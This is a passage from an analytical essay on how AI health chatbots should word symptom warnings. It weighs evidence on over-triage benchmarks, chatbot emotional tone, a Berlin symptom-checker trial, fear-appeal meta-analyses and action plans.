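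*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang et al., 2026) provides much better evidence that models recommend too much care. Its benchmark has 6,232 versions of clinical cases, 7,356 judgements from ten physicians, and 226,191 responses from five models. For each case, the physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. The answer that at least two of three physicians gave for the original version of a case counted as correct.

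Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The comparison on the original cases favours the physicians, because each version had only about three judgements and each physician was graded against a majority that included their own answer. But the gap often widened on the reworded cases, where the physicians didn't have that advantage. The models also differed in the kinds of errors they made. When deciding whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended unnecessary care less often than several other models but made more harmful errors on some reworded cases. DeepSeek-R1-32B sometimes did badly on both measures when deciding on visits and tests.

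The rewording also tests Guo and colleagues' hope that a model could detect anxiety from a user's phrasing. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, others made the language more colourful, and others added hedging or anxious wording. GPT-4o started at 91.7% accuracy, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but colourful language cut its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Across all the changes, in cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and the two least stable models lost 13 and 14. The models' advice did change with the patient's phrasing, but it got worse.

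Anxious people have heart attacks too, so a model that warns less when a user sounds worried might repeat the mistake made with the heart patient who asked whether chest tightness was anxiety. The psychiatrist whom Pan and colleagues consulted similarly said that age, existing illness and especially the risk of heart disease should come first in deciding who can safely rely on a chatbot's reassurance.

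All five models are now old. The more recent ChatGPT Health also over-triaged most of the nonurgent cases in the Mount Sinai test, though OpenAI reports that its latest models rarely escalate unnecessarily. It is also unclear whether chatbots increase medical visits overall, since some users told Gallup that AI had led them to skip a visit.

### Whether chatbots sound more frightening than doctors

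An assistant can recommend the right level of care and still sound alarming. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth website and put them to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash in May 2025. Two coders labelled each sentence as neutral or as one of six emotions. Nearly every answer was mostly neutral, so the useful comparison is the most common emotion after neutral.

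| | Physicians | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear came second | 10% | 11% | 33% |
| Hope came second | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Average length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| Says it isn't a doctor | – | 10% | 58% |

On this measure, ChatGPT's replies were about as fearful as the physicians', though less hopeful, and Gemini's were considerably more fearful. This suggests that alarm is not a general property of chatbots. The length of the replies may matter more. The physicians often replied with a few questions, while the chatbots tended to list possible explanations, so a user could read far more about illness from a chatbot even when the proportion of fearful sentences was the same.

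The coding also mixes tone with content. A sentence stating that an illness can be lethal counted as fear however calmly it was written, so an answer that mentioned more dangers scored as more fearful. Burns and colleagues therefore can't separate framing from the facts included, and they didn't measure how readers reacted.

### The Berlin trial

A randomized trial of a symptom checker, not a chatbot, measured anxiety in real patients. In *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2025) recruited people who had walked into two emergency departments and an emergency practice in Berlin with problems that a nurse had rated as less urgent. Half used Ada Health, an app that lists up to five probable causes, before seeing the doctor, and the others had usual care. The main analysis compared patients' satisfaction with the doctor among 363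 people and found no significant difference between the groups.

Anxiety was a secondary outcome, which patients rated from 0 to 100. Right after patients in the app group used the app, their average rating fell by 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Of the 199 patients who gave ratings, 36 (18%) rated their anxiety more than 5 points higher than before and 52 (26%) more than 5 points lower. After seeing the doctor, 20.8% of the app group and 20.4% of the usual-care group were more anxious than at the start.

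This is evidence against the claim that listing possible illnesses frightens most people. But the researchers compared the two groups only after the doctor's visit, which could have calmed anyone the app had alarmed. The rating taken right after the app has no comparison group, so it can't show what another ten minutes of waiting would have done. The sample was also so small that the final result is consistent with a true difference of about eight percentage points in either direction.

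The setting probably matters more than the statistics. A patient in a waiting room has already sought help, has seen a nurse and will soon see a doctor, so they don't have to decide anything when a serious possibility appears on the screen. The 52-year-old reading answer B at nine in the evening has to decide what to do, may be alone, and can keep asking questions until midnight. The Berlin patients used the app once, at the researchers' request. The trial also excluded anyone who had already consulted a symptom checker about the problem, which would have removed some of the people most prone to repeated checking.

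If checking made very anxious people more anxious and calmed the rest, as in the 2016 study, the average could also be near zero. Schmieding and colleagues acknowledge that people with hypochondriac traits might react differently and that the effect on anxiety might differ at home. The trial therefore gives little reason to warn the average patient less, but it does not settle the concern about anxious users.

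### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

The argument about false alarms applies to all users, not just anxious ones. If an assistant warns whenever the chance of serious illness reaches 0.5%, and someone gets ten warnings right at that threshold, there is about a 95% chance that all ten will be false alarms (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95). Each warning may have been justified by the odds, but warnings would seem meaningless to the user after that experience.

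How much this matters depends on how far the response rate falls. In the earlier example with 20 emergencies, 80% of the selective assistant's users acted on its warnings, and the assistant that warned everyone would do as well if 64% of its users acted. Warning everyone would get more people with emergencies to seek care as long as it cut the response rate by less than a fifth. The example assumed a drop to 40%, which would be a large effect, and anyone who relies on it needs evidence that it happens.

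Guo and colleagues assert that unnecessary tests undermine trust and affect later health decisions, but they give no data on this. Neither the Berlin trial nor the benchmarks can test the claim, because each patient in the trial used the app only once and the benchmarks had no users. An adequate test would give some people frequent false alarms and others few, then compare how many in each group acted on a later warning.

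Pan and colleagues' record covers a long series of warnings to one person, the first author. In May 2024, he reported a heart rate of around 140 and felt he would faint if he stood up. ChatGPT told him to call someone and seek emergency care. He took his prescribed sedative and didn't go, and the record doesn't show why. In June 2025, he woke up dizzy with a blood pressure of about 90/40, which was unlike his usual panic, and called emergency services. He may have learned to discount familiar alarms while still responding to a new one, but he also had no sedative with him that day.

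## The view that a warning works only when it shows what to do

People who hold the third view think that whether a warning gives the user something to do matters more than how often an assistant warns, which is what supporters of the other two views disagree about. They draw on research into fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to move people to a recommended action. Answer B is only half a fear appeal by that definition, because it alarms the 52-year-old without recommending an action.

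### Judging the danger and judging the remedy

Norman, Boer and Seydel (2005), in *Protection Motivation Theory*, trace the idea to research at Yale in the early 1950s. The Yale researchers assumed that fear is unpleasant, so a frightened person tries different responses until the fear subsides, then repeats whatever worked. Following a message's advice may bring relief, but if the message offers none, the person may find relief by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

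R. W. Rogers (1975), in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, broke fear appeals into three parts: how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended action protects against it. Each part shapes a belief in the reader. Severity and susceptibility (the belief that the danger could affect you) make up perceived threat, and response efficacy is the belief that the action works. In the original theory, these beliefs multiply:

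motivation to act = severity × susceptibility × response efficacy

If any of the three is zero, the motivation is also zero. Someone certain that doctors can do nothing about heart disease would have no reason to see one, however frightening the warning.

Rogers revised the theory in 1983 and sorted the beliefs into two judgements. People judge the threat by weighing severity and susceptibility against the rewards of carrying on as before. For the 52-year-old, those rewards include a quiet evening and the comforting belief that it's reflux. People judge how to cope by weighing response efficacy and self-efficacy (the belief that they can carry out the action) against the drawbacks of acting. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, tested these ideas by giving 153 student smokers made-up essays about the dangers of smoking. Students reported stronger intentions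 to stop when the essay described illness as more likely, and when it described stopping as more effective. The results also supported adding self-efficacy to the theory.

The revision also replaced multiplication with addition, because experiments hadn't supported the multiplicative rule. If the beliefs add up, a scarier warning always adds some motivation, even with no action attached. C should then work better than B, but B should still work better than A. That supports the claim that warnings work better when they show what to do, but the claim that they work only then requires a theory in which fear can backfire.

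### How fear could backfire

*Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory that a warning works only when it shows what to do. The model builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how a reader goes from one to the other.

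The reader first judges the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. If it seems serious, they judge whether they can do anything about it (their perceived efficacy). As long as perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat, they deal with the danger. Once the threat seems greater, they manage their fear instead, by refusing to think about the subject (defensive avoidance), playing the danger down, or resenting the message as manipulative. Witte calls the point where they switch the critical point. For someone moderately confident of getting care, more alarm makes them more likely to seek it up to that point and less likely after it.

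Answer A will leave many readers on the first branch, where they take no action. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. Testing for it was simple and cheap, but few people tested, partly because they assumed their own homes had less radon than average. Similarly, A's closing suggestion to see a doctor is easy to follow but does little for a reader who has already decided the problem is a strained muscle.

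Answer B makes the threat seem high and offers no action, but the model doesn't predict that every reader will turn away. When a message contains nothing about efficacy, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs. A reader who can usually see their doctor the same day might make an appointment after reading B. A reader who waited three months for their last appointment might close the app or decide that the assistant is exaggerating. They might also manage their fear in a way that a leaflet doesn't allow, by asking whether it could just be reflux until the assistant gives a comforting answer.

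Answer C should lead more readers to deal with the danger, because it gives them steps they can carry out. It does much less for response efficacy. It says that a doctor needs to check the tightness, but not what good the check would do, so a reader who thinks heart disease is always fatal could still ignore the warning. A sentence such as "Doctors can test for narrowed arteries and treat them" would help.

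The model therefore predicts that the gap between B and C will be widest among people who can get care but doubt it. Among people with a doctor they trust and can easily reach, the two answers might work about equally well.

This is hard to test because no one knows where the critical point lies. Witte tried to locate it by subtracting each person's threat score from their efficacy score. In a worked example, someone with 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy gets −15 and is predicted to avoid the subject. With an efficacy score of 23, they would get +1 and be predicted to act. In a pilot study of 40 students who read a message about preventing AIDS, those with positive results had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but the difference in their intentions to use them was not statistically significant. Witte also standardised both scores within each group of students, which makes the average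 result zero, so roughly half of any group is likely to fall on each side (20 and 19 people in the first study, 78 and 67 in the second). The formula can therefore rank people, but it can't show whether a particular warning has pushed someone past the critical point. Without an independent measure of that point, researchers can also easily explain any result afterwards by saying that efficacy must have been high or low.

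### What makes care seem out of reach

Several ordinary worries could lower a reader's sense of efficacy just after a warning. The table lists the belief each worry affects and an invented sentence that might help.

| The user's worry | What it affects | What an assistant might add |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't afford it." | The cost of acting | "Ask what a visit costs and whether a cheaper clinic can see you today." |
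| "I'll never get an appointment." | Self-efficacy | "Say that you have new chest tightness on the stairs and need to be seen today." |
| "I'd be wasting the doctor's time." | The cost of acting | "Doctors want to check this symptom even though it often turns out to be harmless." |
| "Last time they told me it was nothing." | Response efficacy | "Tell them what has changed since then, and ask what else could cause it." |

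An earlier dismissal may be the hardest of the four worries to answer, because the user has already seen that going didn't help. The dismissal may also have been right, as in Guo and colleagues' example of chest pain that doctors had repeatedly judged benign. Answering all four worries at once would bury the warning in text, but an assistant, unlike a leaflet, can ask what is stopping the user and respond only to that.

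### The tetanus experiment

The best-known evidence for attaching an action to a warning comes from Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and behavior*. They gave students messages about tetanus that varied in how much fear they aroused and whether they included a general recommendation or a specific plan for getting vaccinated. According to *Beyond good intentions* (Todd Rogers, Milkman and colleagues, 2015), the experimenters gave Yale seniors a campus map with the health centre marked and a list of times when shots were available, then asked them to check their weekly schedule and choose a time to go. Of these students, 28% got the shot, compared with 3% of those who received only encouragement and information about the shots.

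Fear made students more favourable to vaccination and strengthened their intentions to get the shot, but the level of fear made no difference to how many got it. An experimenter who measured only intentions would have credited the fear and could have missed the plan's effect. Still, a plan without any fear was not enough to get students to act. This fits the third view well, because it suggests that neither a warning nor a plan works without the other.

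The experiment gives less support to Witte's claim that fear without efficacy drives people away, because even the students without a plan learned that the shots worked and that they could get them on campus. Someone reading B learns only that they are in danger. The experiment is closer to a comparison of C with a version of C that says "see a doctor" but leaves out the details.

The experiment was also small. In groups of 30, for example, 28% and 3% would be about eight students and one, so the result would have changed a lot if a few students had decided differently. The students were being offered protection against a future disease and had no symptoms to worry about. The map, the times and the choice of a time also came together, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered.

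### Larger trials of plans and maps

Later trials tested parts of the package on many more people. In *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions*, Baskin (2018) tested different versions of an email about free flu shots at a large American university. The table compares this trial with the tetanus experiment and three others that Todd Rogers and colleagues describe.

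| Behaviour and people | What the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus shot, Yale seniors | Map, times and choosing a time | 3% | 28% |
| Flu shot, more than 3,000 employees | Space to write down a date and time | 33% | 37% |
| Flu shot, 30,748 students and staff | Map of the clinics | 32% | 34% |
| Colonoscopy, nearly 12,000 employees | Space to write down doctor, clinic and date | 6.2% | 7.2% |
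| Voting, 287,000 people across three groups | Three questions about when and how they would go | 44.9% | 47.0% |

The gains in the large trials were between one and four percentage points, compared with 25 in the tetanus experiment. Small experiments often exaggerate effects, which probably explains part of the difference. But the people in the large vaccination trials also had less to gain from the additions. Every employee in the flu trial received the clinic's time and place, and everyone at Baskin's university could find the clinics by clicking a link. These trials therefore measured what a prompt or a map adds for people who can already find out where to go. They don't measure the difference between B and C, since B leaves out where to go.

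Specific plans seem to work better than vague ones. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues found that asking employees to write down only a date raised flu vaccination by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while asking for a date and a time raised it by 4.2 points. The prompt helped more when the clinic was open for only one day, raising vaccination from 30% to 38%. An assistant that thinks someone should see a doctor this week might therefore do better to ask when they will call than to repeat the advice.

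The voting trial is the closest to a conversation. Before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania, callers asked some people when they would vote, where they would be coming from and how they would get there. Those questions roughly doubled the effect of an ordinary reminder call. A chatbot could easily ask similar questions, though someone frightened about their heart may react to them differently from a voter.

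Baskin also tested fear. Some of the emails asked readers to consider how sick they might feel if they caught flu, or how much work or school they would miss. Neither sentence increased vaccination, but both were mild reminders about a familiar illness, so the result is weak evidence of what a warning as alarming as B would do.

Plans help because people often fail to act on good intentions. Sheeran, Milne and colleagues (2005), in *Implementation Intentions and Health Behaviour*, report that across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not. Some forgot, some had something more pressing to do, and others never worked out the details. As a remedy, the researchers discuss if–then plans, which tie an action to a situation the person will recognise. The safety-netting at the end of C has this form: call 911 if the tightness comes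 on at rest. The reader doesn't have to decide in the middle of the night whether the symptoms are bad enough to call. But according to Todd Rogers and colleagues, such plans only help people who already want to act, so C still has to convince the reader that the danger is real.

### What a better response is worth

The third view also affects the threshold rule, because a warning's wording may change how many ill people and how many well people respond to it. Suppose 1,000 users describe the same symptom and 20 of them are seriously ill. The figures below are invented.

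| Answer | Ill users who see a doctor (of 20) | Well users who see a doctor (of 980) | Extra needless visits per extra ill person seen, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 98 | – |
| B | 10 | 245 | about 74 |
| C | 14 | 196 | about 16 |

Compared with A, answer B gets 2 more ill people to a doctor and causes 147 more visits by well people, or about 74 for each extra ill person. C gets 6 more ill people to a doctor and causes 98 more visits by well people, or about 16 for each extra ill person.

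Someone who thinks a missed illness is 50 times as bad as a needless visit should prefer C to A and A to B. If a missed illness is 199 times as bad, both B and C are better than A, and if it is 10 times as bad, neither is. With these response rates and a ratio of 50 to 1, B is worth giving only if the chance of serious illness is above about 2.9%, and C only if it is above about 0.7%.

The example favors C by assuming that fewer well people go after C than after B, but neither theory gives a reason to expect this. Clear instructions make it easier for everyone to go, and C tells every reader to be seen today. If C instead sent 294 well users to a doctor, more than B did, it would cause about 33 needless visits per extra ill person, still less than half of B's figure. C would do as badly as B only if about 539 of the 980 well users went. So the case for C doesn't require it to calm healthy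 people, as long as it gets more ill people to go.

### When care is unavailable

Critics of the third view point out that an assistant can do little to make people more confident that they can get care if none is available. Baskin's map led to free walk-in clinics with waits of ten minutes or less, and the employees in the flu trial could get their shots at work. The 52-year-old may have no regular doctor and live an hour from a hospital.

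Sheeran and colleagues similarly say that planning can help people who forget or haven't worked out the details, but not people who lack the means or the opportunity. In studies of diet and exercise, intentions predicted behaviour only among people who had control over it. Sheeran and colleagues think economic and policy measures may suit people without that control better than psychological ones.

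Sato and Takasaki, in *Psychic vs. Economic Barriers to Vaccine Take-up*, found something similar in a field experiment on tetanus vaccination in Nigeria. Stressing the severity of the disease made women see it as more severe but didn't lead more of them to get vaccinated, whereas monetary costs strongly affected their decisions. Of the 54 articles covered in the review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, this was the only study that measured what people did.

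C could even backfire for someone who can't get care. It says that a doctor needs to check the tightness today. A user with no doctor and no way to reach a hospital learns that the problem is urgent and that they can't follow the advice. In Witte's model, this combination leads people to manage their fear instead of the danger.

Supporters of the third view can reply that the assistant should offer a step the user can take. It could ask whether they have a doctor, transport and someone to drive them, then suggest a video appointment or a nurse line if they can't get to a clinic. The step still has to lead to the care they need, so booking a check-up for next month isn't enough. Calling a nurse line now, describing the tightness and asking where they can be seen today is nearly as easy as booking that check-up and can lead to an examination.

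An easier first step also gives people another chance to drop out. Suppose that 40 of 100 users would go straight to an emergency department if told to, while 70 would call a nurse line if told to. Telling users to call the nurse line gets more of them examined only if more than 40 of the 70 callers then go where the nurse sends them.

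## Whether fear brings people to care or keeps them away

Witte's claim that a frightening message can drive people away goes back to an experiment about toothbrushing. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) gave American high-school students a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, in three versions. According to a digest of the study in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, all three contained the same information about tooth decay and the same recommendations, but differed in how strongly they appealed to fear. The strongest version mentioned painful or dangerous consequences 71 times and the mildest 18 times.

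A week later, the researchers asked the students how they were looking after their teeth. A net 36% of those who had heard the mildest lecture had moved towards the recommended practices, compared with 22% for the middle version and 8% for the most frightening one. A control group that heard a lecture about the eye didn't change.

Janis and Feshbach attributed the result to defensive avoidance. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they identified: not paying attention, turning against the speaker, and avoiding the message by forgetting it, losing interest or denying the threat.

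The experiment had only about 50 students per version, so 8% is about four students and 36% about 18. The students also reported their own brushing, which is a daily habit rather than a single visit to a doctor. Other researchers soon got mixed results. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*, an early article on the dispute, reports several successful replications but also experiments by Insko and colleagues in which stronger fear worked better. It also counts the Yale tetanus experiment as evidence for stronger fear, although fear in that experiment raised students' intentions but not the number who got the shot.

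### Four attempts to add up the evidence

Later researchers pooled the experiments in meta-analyses. These usually express each result as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) concluded that strong fear appeals persuade people more than weak ones. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when combined with high-efficacy messages, and produced the most defensive responses when combined with low-efficacy messages. This supports Witte's own model, but it doesn't show that frightened people with low efficacy did less than people who got no warning.

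Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, thought that flawed studies had caused much of the confusion, so they included only studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Only six qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but not when it was low. Raising efficacy had a larger effect (d = 0.71), but only when the threat was high. *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012), which Peters and Kok co-wrote, adds that the effect of threat at low efficacy was negative but not quite statistically significant. This result is the best support for the claim that fear can backfire, but it comes from only part of the data in the six studies.

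*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) included far more studies. It covered any experiment that compared a frightening message with a less frightening one, a neutral one or no message, and that measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. There were 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total. The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, and those without one still had an effect of 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that no one had identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

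Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy information matters. They dropped studies that measured only attitudes and kept 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they said the recommended action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that the action was easy, or how to do it, made no detectable difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without).

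| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Outcomes | Effect of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies that varied threat and efficacy independently | Behaviour | 0.31 with high efficacy, none or negative with low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, more fear against less or none | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.29 overall, 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
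| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, more fear against less or none | Intentions and behaviour | 0.31 overall, 0.35 with response efficacy, 0.18 without |

Bigsby and Albarracín would count answer C's instructions as self-efficacy information. Based on their finding about response efficacy, telling users that doctors can treat narrowed arteries, which C doesn't do, would help more than the instructions do.

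But the evidence against self-efficacy information is limited. Of the 84 papers in the meta-analysis, only one varied the two kinds of efficacy information independently. The others varied them together, varied only one, or happened to include them, so messages with and without self-efficacy information may have differed in other ways. Telling students that they can use a condom also probably adds little because most of them already know that. Instructions may help more when someone has chest tightness at nine in the evening and doesn't know where to go.

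Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information in frightening messages. Adding this information had a large effect (d = 0.79). However, some of the comparison groups had read that the action was difficult or might not work, so the gap is larger than it would be against a message that didn't mention efficacy.

### What an effect of 0.29 means

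With a d of 0.29, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

It's easier to judge the effect as a number of visits. Tannenbaum and colleagues turned yes-or-no results into d by taking the logarithm of the odds ratio and dividing it by 1.81. Running this backwards gives

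odds ratio = e^(0.29 × 1.81) ≈ 1.69

If 30 of 100 people would see a doctor after a mild message, about 42 would go after a frightening one. If 10 would go after the mild message, the number rises to about 16, and if 80 would go, to about 87.

That is a worthwhile gain from a change of wording, but the calculation treats 0.29 as an effect on behaviour. It is an average over attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Albarracín, an author of both later meta-analyses, told the University of Illinois for *There is something to fear* (2015) that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", while also calling the effect small. But an odds ratio of 1.69 can raise a probability by at most 69%, and only when very few people would have acted anyway.

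The participants were also young, averaging about 23 years old, and most of the samples were of university students. In the 45 samples from the general population, the effect was only 0.14, which would raise the 30 visits to about 36. The confidence intervals for students and the general population overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, 0.14 is probably a better starting guess for a 52-year-old.

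### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Everyone in this debate accepts that fear appeals work better when people believe they can do something effective, but they disagree about what happens when people don't believe it. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that fear without efficacy has less effect or none, from a strong one, that it does harm. Their data support the weak hypothesis, while Peters and colleagues' result at low efficacy points towards the strong one.

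Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. A proper test of the strong hypothesis has to vary threat and efficacy independently. For the 52-year-old, that would take four answers: calm with clear steps, alarming with clear steps, calm without steps, and alarming without steps. Comparing the two answers without steps would show what alarm does to people who have been given nothing to do. Answers B and C are the two alarming ones, so comparing them can show that steps help but not that alarm harms. Most of the 248 samples in the larger meta-analysis did not come from studies that varied both factors this way.

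An average can also hide a group that a message harms. Suppose fear has an effect of 0.40 on the three-quarters of an audience who feel able to act, and −0.05 on the rest, who feel helpless. The average is about 0.29. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared whole studies with each other, so they couldn't have seen a backfire that affected only a minority of the people in each study.

The "no efficacy statement" category is also a poor match for answer B, which recommends no action. People in the 154 samples without an efficacy statement were told about a danger and what to do about it, but not that the action was easy or would work. The 0.21 therefore doesn't estimate the effect of a warning that leaves readers to work out what to do.

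Other results fit the strong hypothesis poorly. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, which Tannenbaum and colleagues reanalysed, the most frightening message had its largest advantage over a moderately frightening one (d = 1.06) in the low-efficacy group. Witte's model predicts the reverse. Bigsby and Albarracín found that even messages that cast doubt on the recommended action had a positive average effect (0.23, from 17 comparisons). But a reader told that condoms sometimes fail may still believe that they mostly work, so these messages don't necessarily leave readers with low perceived efficacy.

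Whether a frightening message appears to work also depends on the outcome measured. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments on road-safety messages. The messages frightened people a great deal (r = 0.64) but had no significant effect on driving measures in the laboratory. The effect for driving was also small and not significant in the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected. Asking users whether a warning had worried them would therefore tell a tester very little about whether they then called anyone.

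### The 2018 dispute

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) revived the argument with *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence: The false belief in fear appeals*, which drew seven commentaries. They argued that a threatening message has no effect or may backfire unless people have both high self-efficacy and high response efficacy, and that most of the evidence for fear appeals came from studies that couldn't test this.

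Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) replied with evidence from cigarette packs. In their earlier trial with about 2,100 smokers, 40% of those who had pictorial warnings on their packs for four weeks tried to quit, compared with 34% of those whose packs had only text warnings. The pictures slightly increased smokers' confidence that they could quit, even though they didn't come with a quitline number or any other self-efficacy message. Brewer and colleagues agreed that the warnings would probably work better with such a message.

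The trial shows that a warning can change behaviour without encouragement. It doesn't refute the claim about people with low efficacy, because smokers may know several ways of quitting and some will feel able to try. The average effect across all smokers is again weak evidence about those who feel unable to try.

More recent evidence hasn't resolved this. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment that did vary both threat and efficacy, in articles read by women recruited from the community. The more threatening article didn't strengthen their intentions to follow the measures. People had already heard about the danger of COVID for months, so a threatening article may have had little to add. The experiment also measured intentions, so it wouldn't have met Peters and colleagues' entry rules. *Fear appeals to promote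 better health behaviors* notes that institutions are as divided as researchers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance opposes them.

An assistant should prefer C to B whichever hypothesis is true. An alarming answer without a credible action wastes an opportunity if the weak hypothesis is true, and it also does damage if the strong one is. The dispute matters for users whom advice can't help much, such as those with no way to reach care, because only the strong hypothesis gives a reason to tone down the alarm for them.

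### People who already have symptoms

Nearly all of these experiments tried to frighten people who felt well. The 52-year-old already has a symptom and may be frightened before the assistant replies. Research on patients who delay seeking care is closer to this situation, but it is mostly observational.

Dubayova, van Dijk and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of the intensity of fear on patient's delay regarding health care seeking behavior*, reviewed studies of people with cancer and people who had had heart attacks. More intense fear generally went with seeking help earlier. This counts against the idea that frightened people mostly avoid care, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Crushing chest pain causes both fear and a quick call for an ambulance, so the two would go together even if fear had no effect. Patients also reported their fear afterwards, when they knew the diagnosis.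 And studies that recruit patients in hospitals exclude anyone who was too frightened to come.

What people are afraid of seems to matter as much as how afraid they are. Smith, Pope and Botha (2005) combined 32 qualitative studies of patients who had been slow to report cancer symptoms. Some patients feared cancer itself and the pain and death they associated with it. Others feared embarrassment, because the symptom was in an intimate place or might turn out to be trivial. A stronger warning might help someone who fears embarrassment, since it makes the symptom sound worth a doctor's time, but it could make things worse for someone who fears cancer itself.

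*Cancer Fear* (Vrinten, Waller and colleagues, 2015) found a similar split among about 8,000 British adults aged 55 to 64 who had been offered bowel cancer screening. People who worried a lot about cancer, or feared it more than other diseases, were more willing to be screened. People who felt uncomfortable thinking about cancer were no less willing, but fewer of them turned up, a problem that a survey of intentions would have missed. Screening is for people without symptoms, though, and someone who has noticed a lump can't avoid thinking about cancer as easily as someone who has received an invitation in the post.

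### People who would rather not know

Psychologists and economists have studied this reluctance as information avoidance. Sweeny, Melnyk and colleagues (2010) define it as any behaviour intended to prevent or delay learning available but potentially unwanted information. In their account, people avoid information because it might force them to change a belief they value or do something they don't want to do, or because it would feel bad. All three reasons could apply to the 52-year-old, who may think of themselves as healthy, not want to spend the night in an emergency department, and dread the result.

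In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) point out that people turn down information even when it is free and would help them decide. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. People can also avoid information without refusing it outright, by paying little attention to it, interpreting it in their own favour or forgetting it.

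People are more willing to hear bad news when they think something can be done about it. Dawson, Savitsky and Dunning (2006) found that people were less interested in being tested for a disease when they believed it couldn't be treated. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's result, which comes from a different line of research. It is another reason to tell the 52-year-old that doctors can treat narrowed arteries, and to say so close to the warning, before they can stop reading.

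People who ask an assistant about a symptom have already chosen to find out something, so those most determined not to know won't be among them. Those who do ask may want only part of the answer. Someone who types "can stairs strain a chest muscle?" has picked a question that can have a comforting answer, and an assistant that answers only that question will help them avoid the more important one of whether the pain could be coming from their heart.

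### The REACT trial

If fear and knowledge bring people to care, a large campaign about heart attack symptoms should shorten delays in seeking it. Luepker, Raczynski and colleagues (2000) tested this in the Rapid Early Action for Coronary Treatment (REACT) trial. They matched 20 US cities in pairs and ran an 18-month campaign in one city of each pair. The campaign taught people to recognise the symptoms and call 911 quickly, through mass media, community groups, doctors and patient education.

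Before the campaign, half the patients took more than about 140 minutes to reach hospital after their symptoms started. Delays then fell by 4.7% a year in the campaign cities and by 6.8% a year in the comparison cities, a difference that was not statistically significant. But ambulance use by patients with heart disease rose by about 20% more in the campaign cities than in the comparison cities. The number of people who came to emergency departments with chest pain didn't increase significantly.

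REACT emphasised recognising symptoms and acting on them, so it wasn't a test of fear, but its result counts against the idea that giving people a clear action is enough. People in the campaign cities learned what to do, and more of them did it once they had decided to go, but they didn't decide any sooner. Of the five steps, the campaign may have improved the last without helping people believe that the pain they were feeling was the kind it had described.

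The trial is somewhat reassuring for people who want more warnings, because a public campaign about chest pain ran for a year and a half without filling emergency departments with healthy people. But a campaign that reached each resident occasionally is very different from an assistant that answers every question about chest pain with a personal warning.

### From a lecture to a private conversation

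An assistant has one clear advantage over the REACT campaign, which is that it can warn people about a symptom while they have it. They don't have to remember an advertisement and decide whether it applies. Fear-appeal research suggests that this should help. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only the reader's own risk had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only how serious the danger was, although the first figure comes from 20 samples and is very uncertain. Messages were also more effective when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) than when they recommended a habit (0.21). Calling a doctor about chest tightness is much more like getting a vaccination than like flossing every day, so the dental experiment may be a poor guide here.

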